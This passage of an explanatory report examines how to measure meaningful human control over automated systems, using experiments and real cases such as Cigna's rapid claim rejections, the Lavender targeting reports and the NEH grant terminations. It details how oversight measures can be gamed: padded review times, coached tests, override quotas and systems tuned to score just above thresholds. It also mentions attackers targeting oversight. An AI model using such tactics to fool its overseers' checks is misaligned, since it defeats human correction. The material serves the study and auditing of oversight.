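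The links between behaviour and ratings were much weaker. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links and confirmed one. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Slower reactions went with higher ratings of sufficient control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

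With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. A standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. The link with feeling understood meets this threshold, but the link between slow reactions and felt control does not and needs another experiment to confirm it.

Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and reacted late, but complacency does not explain the whole pattern, because drivers also reported more control with shared steering, where they reacted faster. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers more aware of steering the car. If so, people could report more control over a system that forces them to make large, last-second corrections than over one that lets them make small, early ones.

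Felt control also had no detectable link with the time to collision (slope 0.03, p = 0.62), so drivers who came close to hitting the motorcyclist felt about as much in control as those who kept well away. Drivers experienced a lack of resistance in the wheel as understanding, but the car could not have understood anyone because it followed a recorded path with fixed settings.

The sample was small and mostly academic, and the drivers could not brake or accelerate. Each rating also measured a complex idea with a single question. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method and stress that feeling in control does not prove that a person is in control.

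### Supervising a firefighting robot

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked a focus group of five experts how to measure control over a robot that makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a human supervisor, who can also take back decisions the robot has kept. Most of the experts saw value in the method Calvert described for automated cars, which takes the lowest of several ratings, but they wanted to see every rating. They accepted outcomes only as indirect evidence of control, because a person in full control can still make a bad decision.

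Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, then tested a version of this method on 72 people in a simple computer game. Each participant worked with two robots that searched burning offices for victims. The robots estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on ratings by 54 other people. When a rescue was needed in a building above the safe temperature and far from the source of the fire, the formula was:

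- sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building could collapse

With 40 minutes left, the sensitivity is 4.47. One robot handed the human every decision with a sensitivity above 3.5, so it would hand over this one. The more autonomous robot handed over only those above 5.0, so it would make this decision itself. People in the survey became uncomfortable with robots deciding once the sensitivity reached about 4.2. The researchers therefore counted this as a case in which the supervisor should step in.

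They measured five components and converted each to a scale from 0 to 100%:

1. Ratings of the supervisor's own control, including time pressure and comfort with the decisions.
2. Right answers to questions about the situation, asked while the game was paused.
3. Right answers to questions about the robot's behaviour.
4. The share of the robot's allocations that the supervisor handled correctly.
5. Ratings of moral responsibility.

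The control score was the lowest of the five, averaging 46.9% with the more autonomous robot and 50.6% with the less autonomous one. This difference was statistically significant but small, even though the more autonomous robot left 19% of decisions to the human and the less autonomous one left 71%. Only 53% of participants noticed that the robots differed. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision that the human should have taken over, participants intervened 27% of the time on average.

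Part of the difference in scores is built into the fourth component. The less autonomous robot already passed on everything above 3.5, so a supervisor who never intervened would get full marks for handling its allocations. The same supervisor would get a lower mark with the more autonomous robot. This component determined the final score in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and in 1% with the less autonomous one.

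The score is also imprecise. It equals the lowest component, which is most often the participant's result on eight questions about the robot. One more right answer adds 12.5 points, over three times the difference between the robots. Taking the lowest component also pushes scores down, because a component can be lowest through bad luck. Someone who averages 60% on each of two eight-question tests will average about 50% on the worse of the two.

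A final score based on the lowest component can also hide changes in behaviour. Some participants saw the possible consequences of each option whenever the robot allocated a decision. They took over more decisions than those who saw technical explanations or no explanation, but their control scores were not detectably higher.

Verhagen and colleagues could not test whether a higher score leads to better rescues, because most participants rescued all the victims and the rest rescued at least 82%. The standard for correct interventions was based on how comfortable people felt, so we cannot infer from it that taking over at 4.2 would have saved anyone.

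### The sense of agency

Psychologists have studied the feeling of control for much longer than engineers have tried to measure meaningful human control. They call this feeling the sense of agency, meaning the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. Researchers measure it explicitly by asking people how much control they felt, or implicitly by looking for traces of the feeling in perception. For example, people tend to perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it really was.

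*Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, a master's thesis (Tiebosch, 2024), reviews experiments in which people's sense of agency did not follow their direct control. In 2015, Wen and colleagues found that people could feel more agency when a computer helped them do better, even though the help reduced their direct control. In 2021, Wen and colleagues found that a system could act against people's immediate intentions without weakening their sense of agency, as long as it served their broader goals. Aoyagi and colleagues reported the same year that agency can rise without any direct intervention.

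Tiebosch argues that these results support the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to human reasons but not necessarily to every input. For example, a driver may want both to turn left now and to arrive alive. A car that blocks a turn into oncoming traffic overrides the immediate intention to serve the more important one, and on this view the driver has kept control.

The same results make a sense of agency a poor test of tracking. A system that happens to do what someone wants can produce a strong sense of agency even if it would have done the same thing had they wanted something else. The recorded path in the Delft simulator gave some drivers this sense. To establish tracking, a researcher has to change what the person wants, or the facts that matter to them, and see whether the system's behaviour changes too.

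Different measures of the feeling may also give different answers, so a researcher who used only one could reach a very different conclusion from a researcher who used another. Tiebosch cites a 2012 study by Berberian and colleagues in which implicit and explicit measures were clearly correlated. But *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) found that implicit agency rose in morally difficult situations, while people reported less responsibility when they worked with either of two AIs. These two results do not contradict each other, because they compare different conditions and responsibility is not the same as agency.

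### Whether feelings, actions and outcomes agree

Ratings of control agree most clearly with measurements when both are averaged for each design. Shared steering had higher ratings of control, faster reactions and more time before a collision, and in Douer and Meyer's responsibility experiments, average ratings closely followed the measured human share. Within each kind of steering, however, higher ratings of control went with slower reactions. Average ratings may therefore help a manufacturer choose between two steering systems, but they are poor evidence that a particular driver was in control on a particular trip.

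In the triage experiment, by contrast, compliance and the number of survivors differed between designs, but felt control did not. Van den Bosch and colleagues call their three measures complementary because the measures assess control in different ways. But measures can also disagree because one of them does not work, as probably happened with the moral score. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to know, independently of the measures, how much control people had.

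Outcomes alone cannot show how much control the human had. The number of survivors came from a model of patients' health that the researchers wrote to give plausible feedback and do not claim is medically valid. Advice and division produced the most survivors, but good software could have caused that regardless of who was in control. An expert in Verhagen and colleagues' focus group said that single outcomes can mislead but that a large enough number of them gives a very good overall picture. This holds only if researchers can separate the human's contribution from the machine's.

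### A stronger validation study

A better experiment would change the conditions for control directly and check whether the measures change too. The three Dutch experiments compared complete designs, so several conditions changed at once. In the triage experiment, for instance, the autonomous software made the decisions and also left people no chance to correct them.

The benefits office could serve as the setting. Suppose researchers randomly assign 240 reviewers to eight groups of 30, one for each combination of these conditions:

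| Condition | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The letter goes out after 30 seconds | The letter goes out after 3 minutes |
| Information | The reviewer sees only the recommendation | The reviewer also sees the claimant's documents |
| Authority | The system rejects half of all overrides at random | The system carries out every override |

All groups would review the same 100 invented claims with the same software recommendations. Ten of the recommendations would be wrong, and these should include both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Keeping the software identical would prevent the problem with guideline compliance, where better help could be mistaken for more control. The researchers would have to spread the longer reviews over several days, or tiredness could reduce the benefit of the extra time.

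Every reviewer contributes to the test of all three conditions, so each test compares two groups of 120 people. If reviewers correct about half of the faults, and their true correction rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 8 points. It could also test whether the effect of one condition depends on another, for example whether extra time helps only reviewers who have documents to read. To have the same chance of detecting this, the effect would have to differ by about 15 points between reviewers with and without documents.

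The researchers should state beforehand which measures they expect to change. Cutting authority should halve the share of overrides that take effect, but it should leave reviewers' d′ unchanged if they record their private judgement before deciding. Removing the documents should lower d′ but not the share of submitted overrides that take effect. If scores on a questionnaire about authority change as much when the documents are removed as when authority is cut, the questionnaire probably measures general satisfaction. Shorter deadlines may lower several measures, including d′.

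A few weeks later, the same reviewers would handle new claims with new kinds of fault. The researchers would use the control scores from the first round and a formula fixed in advance to predict whether each reviewer would correct each fault before the letter went out. Agreement between raters, such as Nayak and colleagues found between three instances of a language model, cannot replace this test.

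The forecasts have to beat simple alternatives. A score could look successful just because it distinguishes reviewers who have three minutes from those who have 30 seconds, a difference a regulator could find in the office's rules. The researchers should therefore compare the score's forecasts with one that assigns each reviewer their group's average, and with simpler measures such as the override rate and a single question about how much control reviewers feel they have.

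Even a very good score can predict only modestly better than the group average. If forecasts based on group averages get a Brier score of 0.21, and true rates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, forecasts based on each reviewer's true rate would still get about 0.19, because nobody can foresee which faults a reviewer will catch. Going from 0.21 to 0.20 would be nearly half of the possible improvement.

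Too few faults could also make a valid measure look worthless. With ten faults in each round, reviewers' results in the two rounds would correlate at only about 0.5, even if each reviewer's skill stayed the same and both rounds tested it equally well. With 40 faults in each, the correlation would be about 0.8. The researchers could include 40 faults without making faults more common by giving each reviewer 400 claims per round.

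After each round, the researchers should ask reviewers why they let faults through. The experts in the firefighting study agreed that the reasons for a miss matter, since an overloaded supervisor may need a different system and an inexperienced one may need training. The answers would also show whether reviewers in the low-authority groups had stopped trying because the system had rejected their earlier overrides.

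A score that passes in one office may fail in another with different software or more experienced staff, so the researchers should repeat the forecasts in such an office without adjusting the formula. The study would also need a separate test of moral control, because all its seeded faults have agreed answers. That test could use pairs of claims that differ in one fact, such as whether illness caused a missed appointment, and check whether the decision changes as the reviewer said it should.

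## How the measures can be gamed or misread

Reviewers in a validation study gain nothing from a high score, but people have a reason to raise the score once a ministry uses it to approve systems or a company uses it to set bonuses. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. For example, careful reviewers usually take longer than careless ones, so a long review is a sign of care. But if the benefits office requires at least a minute for each claim, careless reviewers can wait for the minute to pass, and their reviews look like everyone else's.

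People game a measure when they raise the number without improving control. People can also misread a number that no one has gamed. For example, a reviewer may look passive because the software is good and rarely needs overriding, and a system may look lawful because it is well controlled, even when it is not lawful. Harder tests can expose gaming, but correcting a misreading takes other evidence about what the number means.

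### Rehearsed drills and coached tests

Suppose the benefits office must show that its supervisors stop a faulty agent in time in 90% of drills. Every drill uses the same fault, in which the agent suddenly starts refusing valid claims. Even if the drills come on random days, supervisors soon learn to watch the refusal rate. An auditor could compare this fault with one they have never practised, such as payments to the wrong bank accounts. These results are invented:

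| | Wrongful refusals | Payments to wrong accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in time before the rehearsals | 60% | 55% |
| Stopped in time after the rehearsals | 95% | 58% |

The rehearsals raised the supervisors' score by 35 points on the familiar fault, wrongful refusals, but by only 3 on the new one. The auditor needs the results from before the rehearsals, because a low score on the new fault could otherwise mean that the fault is harder to spot. The supervisors did get better at stopping wrongful refusals, so rehearsing isn't cheating in itself. Their 95% score on that fault is misleading only if the office presents it as their chance of stopping any kind of fault.

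Coaching can inflate scores on a comprehension test. Suppose the test has 20 yes-or-no questions about the software, and trainers teach reviewers the answers to 16 of them. A reviewer who remembers those answers and guesses the rest can expect to get 18 right, or 90%. On 20 new questions, the same reviewer could expect to get 10 right by guessing. A tester could mix new questions with old ones and report the two scores separately.

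A supplier can also raise the score without coaching anyone, by choosing easy questions. The type of question made a large difference in Hong and Roth's experiment, so someone other than the supplier should choose the questions.

### What review time can prove

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, rejected claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm checked whether each test or treatment matched the diagnoses for which the company would pay. Former employees said that doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two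 months.

An average this short is strong evidence that doctors read hardly any of the files. They could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, even if they had spent no time on the rest. At a minute each, 121,000 claims would have taken one doctor about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It also said the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care.

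The times show that the doctors' signatures were poor evidence of medical judgement, but not how many of the rejections were wrong. A claim with the wrong diagnosis code may deserve rejection, and a computer can find such a claim without a doctor.

Reviewers could meet a minimum viewing time without examining claims any more carefully. If a doctor leaves a batch of 50 claims on the screen for a minute, the log may record a minute for each claim, although the doctor spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An auditor can detect this by adding up the times, since 600 one-minute reviews fit into an eight-hour day only if they overlap. Reviewers who open one claim at a time and wait out the minute are harder to catch, but their reviews all last just over a minute, whereas honest reviews usually take longer for thicker files.

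A reviewer can also spend the time on a check that cannot find the error. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call, describes software that the Israeli army allegedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. According to its sources, six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting, the army knew that about 10% of the marks were errors. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and checking only that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

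Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. A check that only confirms the person is male would catch the five women and miss the 95 men. It would still miss the men if the officer spent 20 minutes on it instead of 20 seconds. Review time can therefore rule out a careful check when it is very short, but it cannot prove that one happened.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partly compatible, because in both, software gathers information before a human acts. They differ on what the human then did. The IDF cites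 its directives, while the officers describe what they did and say that nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence.

Records of what analysts opened before each approval could help settle the dispute, but outsiders do not have them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

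### Override quotas

New rules in Colorado give employers a reason to collect overrides. The state's law on automated decisions lets people request "meaningful human review" of some decisions that go against them (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that the rules the attorney general adopted in November 2026 also presume that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the recruiter saw the score beforehand.

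An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter reviewed other substantial information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer's decision departed from the AI's output also counts. The rules are not yet final, and a court has paused enforcement of the law while it considers a legal challenge.

Colorado's rules set no quota for departures, but an employer who wanted this kind of evidence might tell recruiters to reject the software's advice now and then. Suppose the benefits office went further and required its reviewers to override 5% of recommendations. The software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, so the quota is 50 overrides:

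| Reviewer | Mistakes corrected | Sound recommendations overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Finds every mistake, then fills the quota | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Fills the quota at random | 1 | 49 | 68 |

Because the quota exceeds the number of mistakes, even a perfect reviewer would have to override some correct decisions, and would leave more errors than the software makes alone. A reviewer who chose at random would have the same override rate, and the random choices would also raise their causal share. An auditor could tell the two apart by checking a sample of their overrides, since about 40% of the perfect reviewer's would be right, compared with 2% of the random reviewer's. A rush of overrides in the last days of each month would also be a warning sign.

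Productivity targets can also push the rate down. Gaube and colleagues warn about targets that reward people for quickly accepting AI output. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared cases, so a doctor who stopped to read the files would have looked slow.

### Powers that nobody can safely use

An official can hold a power on paper while others make the decisions. The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy. By law, its chair has final authority over its grants and takes advice from a council of experts. In April 2025, its grantees received termination notices for more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

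In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal court found that officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had exercised "decisive authority" over which grants to end, though they had no legal authority to do so. The complaint in *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (Just Security, 2026) alleges that the acting chair admitted to staff a day later that DOGE had written the letters, and that the chair had not known the full scope of the terminations.

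A measure based on the organisation chart would have given the chair a perfect score for authority. Disagreements are better evidence because they show whose view prevails. ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, reports that some terminations went against the conclusions of the agency's own staff.

If reviewers are afraid to use a power, there will be no disagreements to study. Suppose reviewers in the benefits office are allowed to halt the software, but the last one who did lost their contract. The office can truthfully report that every reviewer has a working stop button and that nobody used it all year. To test the power, an auditor could ask a reviewer to halt the software over a planted fault, without telling the manager about the test. If the manager presses the reviewer to restart the software or leave the fault out of the report, reviewers can't safely use the power. The auditor would have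 to tell the manager about the test afterwards, so that the reviewer doesn't suffer for taking part.

### Scores just above a threshold

Nayak and colleagues warn that a system built to score just above a threshold will score just below it when someone else scores it. Their hypothetical defence system passes by so little that slightly stricter scoring would make it fail. High scores elsewhere can also compensate for a weak override.

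A state could also pass by lowering the threshold, which depends partly on two numbers that have to be chosen. Reducing the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm from 15 to 5 lowers the threshold from 0.875 to 0.835. Reducing the estimated probability that the target is civilian lowers the threshold by another 0.07 for each 0.10. A state that chose both numbers itself could pass without changing its weapon.

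Regulators can look for gaming by comparing the scores of many systems. Suppose 12 systems score within 0.02 above the threshold and only one scores within 0.02 below it. If each system were equally likely to fall on either side, 12 or more of the 13 would pass less than 0.2% of the time. The split could have an innocent cause, since suppliers may improve a system until it passes and then stop. An independent team should therefore score the 12 systems again. Some may fail just because their first score was lucky, but if nearly all of them fall well below the threshold, the original scores were probably inflated.

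### Reading too much into an honest number

A low override rate can reflect a good process. At the NEH, chairs have historically followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. A senior official testified that they did so because they trusted the peer review each proposal had already undergone. But a chair who signed everything without reading it would also have a low override rate, as would one who was afraid to disagree.

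Banks face the same ambiguity with AI. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about workers who overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right. Planted faults, combined with reviewers' private judgements, can help to distinguish the explanations:

| Why the override rate is low | Planted faults noticed in private | Planted faults rejected |
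|---|---|---|
| The software is accurate and the reviewer is alert | Most | Most |
| The reviewer is passive | Few | Few |
| The reviewer fears reprisal | Most | Few |

Checking only real decisions is less reliable, because a sample from accurate software may contain no errors for a passive reviewer to miss. The office might conclude that its reviewer was doing well, and learn that the reviewer was missing errors only after an update made the software worse.

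A low rate of successful appeals is easy to misread too. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal this kind of rejection. Suppose 10% of the 300,000 rejections were wrong, and people with wrongful rejections were no more likely to appeal than anyone else. Of the 30,000 people with a valid complaint, 1,500 would appeal. Even if they all won, the company would reverse only 0.5% of its rejections, one-twentieth of the true error rate.

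Readers can also mistake a high score for proof that a system is safe or lawful. The DOGE officials at the NEH had a great deal of control over their software, and would have scored well on authority and on time to intervene. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the agency's staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and asked whether each related "at all to DEI". Fox and a colleague chose which grants to examine and what to ask, and they were free to reject its answers.

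The two officials would have scored badly on understanding. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT flagged, for instance, a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Neither official read the grant applications.

The court found that the terminations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that the officials had no power to order them. A better understanding of ChatGPT would not have made the terminations lawful. According to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, the court also held that using AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor gives the government freedom to engage in it. Measures of control can help establish who was responsible for a decision, but a court still has to judge the decision itself.

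### Moral crumple zones

A good score can also direct blame at the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame despite having little control. She argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the situation and cut back the flow of cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. An override log has the same defect as the light if it records clicks on "reject" but not whether the letter went out.

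A measured probability can make such blame look scientific. Suppose tests show that supervisors intervene in time in 85% of emergencies. If 60 supervisors each face two emergencies a year, they will fail 18 times a year on average, even if they all perform as well as they did in the tests. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of negligence, but a manager might argue that a supervisor who failed must have been careless because most people succeed.

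Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how people share out responsibility when a team makes a harmful mistake. In four experiments with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or another human. The team then did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story left unclear who had caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being the employee themselves:

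| Experiment | Who the employee was | Rating when the partner was an AI | Rating when the partner was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the partner was an AI rather than a human, even though the two teams did the same work. They saw the AI as less autonomous than a human partner, and the researchers' analysis suggests this explains the shift. The researchers found no support for two other explanations, that working with AI threatens people's self-worth and that people think AI lacks a mind.

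The result fits Elish's account but does not fully test it. The stories did not state that the employee had little control, so participants may reasonably have assumed that the human was in charge. A direct test would vary how much the employee could have done and check whether the ratings change with it. Participants also judged imaginary mistakes, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. Still, an organisation investigating a real failure should expect people to overrate the human's part when the evidence is unclear, and should establish what that person could have changed before assigning blame.

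### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects to relying on human oversight at all. In a 2022 article, Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. An agency that ought to abandon a bad system can keep it by adding a reviewer. Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, also warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

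Defenders of measurement can reply that people discover empty oversight by measuring it. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands showed how little protection manual approval gave. Cigna's own productivity records exposed the 1.2-second reviews. Without those records, the public would have had little more than former employees' accounts to weigh against the doctors' signatures.

But measurement can also lend legitimacy to a system. According to officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred targets by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The officers say they no longer had to verify each target after that. One said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. The 90% would probably not have held for them, because a lower cut-off lets in weaker matches. If these accounts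 are right, the army used a measurement to justify giving up control and kept relying on it after lowering the cut-off.

Whether a measure exposes empty oversight or excuses it depends on who sees the results and what happens if they are bad. Cigna had its records for months before reporters obtained them. Green's own remedy would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. That evidence would have to come from measurement, so Green's position is closer to the reply than it first appears. A poor result must be able to stop the system. A good result would show only that the oversight works, and the agency would still have to defend the system's purpose.

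Gaube and colleagues point out that it is difficult to define criteria for compliance with legal duties, and that standard evaluation methods may not capture how people, technology and organisations work together. An agency could meet every published criterion and still have weak oversight.

### Safeguards

Unannounced seeded failures are the best single protection against reviewers who simply let the time pass or memorise answers, because reviewers can catch an unfamiliar fault reliably only by examining the case. They stop working if reviewers learn to recognise them, for instance if the invented claimants all have new reference numbers. The tester can check by giving reviewers 20 old claims, ten of them planted, and asking which ones were planted. If reviewers do no better than chance, the planted claims are probably well disguised. An outside tester should choose the faults, because an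 office that tests itself can plant easy ones.

Independent scoring matters most when the organisation benefits from a particular answer. Cigna refused to pay for a customer, Nick van Terheyden, to have a $350 vitamin D blood test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, which only a test could have provided. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case does not prove that outsiders judge better, but it shows how a second review inside the same organisation can repeat the first one's mistake. Outside scorers also need access to the records and an income that does not depend on giving good scores.

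Using several measures helps if faking a good score on one worsens the score on another. For example, a reviewer who flags everything catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. The measures give little protection if the same paperwork satisfies all of them. Employers in Colorado could document that a recruiter had time, authority, expertise and other information to read, and could add a few departures from the AI's advice, without recording how often the recruiter catches a mistake.

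Publishing the uncertainty in a result makes it harder for an office to pass by luck. Suppose supervisors must intervene in time in at least 80% of drills, and the ministry requires the whole plausible range to lie above that floor. An office that succeeds in 45 of 50 drills does not pass yet, because its plausible range is about 78% to 97%. With 90 successes in 100 drills, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%, and the office passes. This rule rewards offices for testing more, although small offices may struggle to run enough drills. It does not protect against rehearsal, because repeating a familiar drill a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of how supervisors perform on that drill, rather than of how well they would intervene in unfamiliar situations.

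Publishing the results also creates a security risk. Gaube and colleagues note that attackers can target the oversight itself, and they might use a detailed profile to find the hour when supervisors miss the most. A ministry could publish the overall results and give the hourly figures only to auditors.

Scores should normally rate systems and organisations rather than individual operators. This reduces the pressure on reviewers to fill a quota or hide mistakes, and draws attention to conditions that managers control, such as workload and access to evidence. Individual results are also too imprecise for most comparisons. Organisations can still game their own scores, and a collective score could shield a reviewer who deliberately ignores obvious faults. The office can investigate such a reviewer separately, using evidence of what they saw and could do, and reserve individual test results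 for training.
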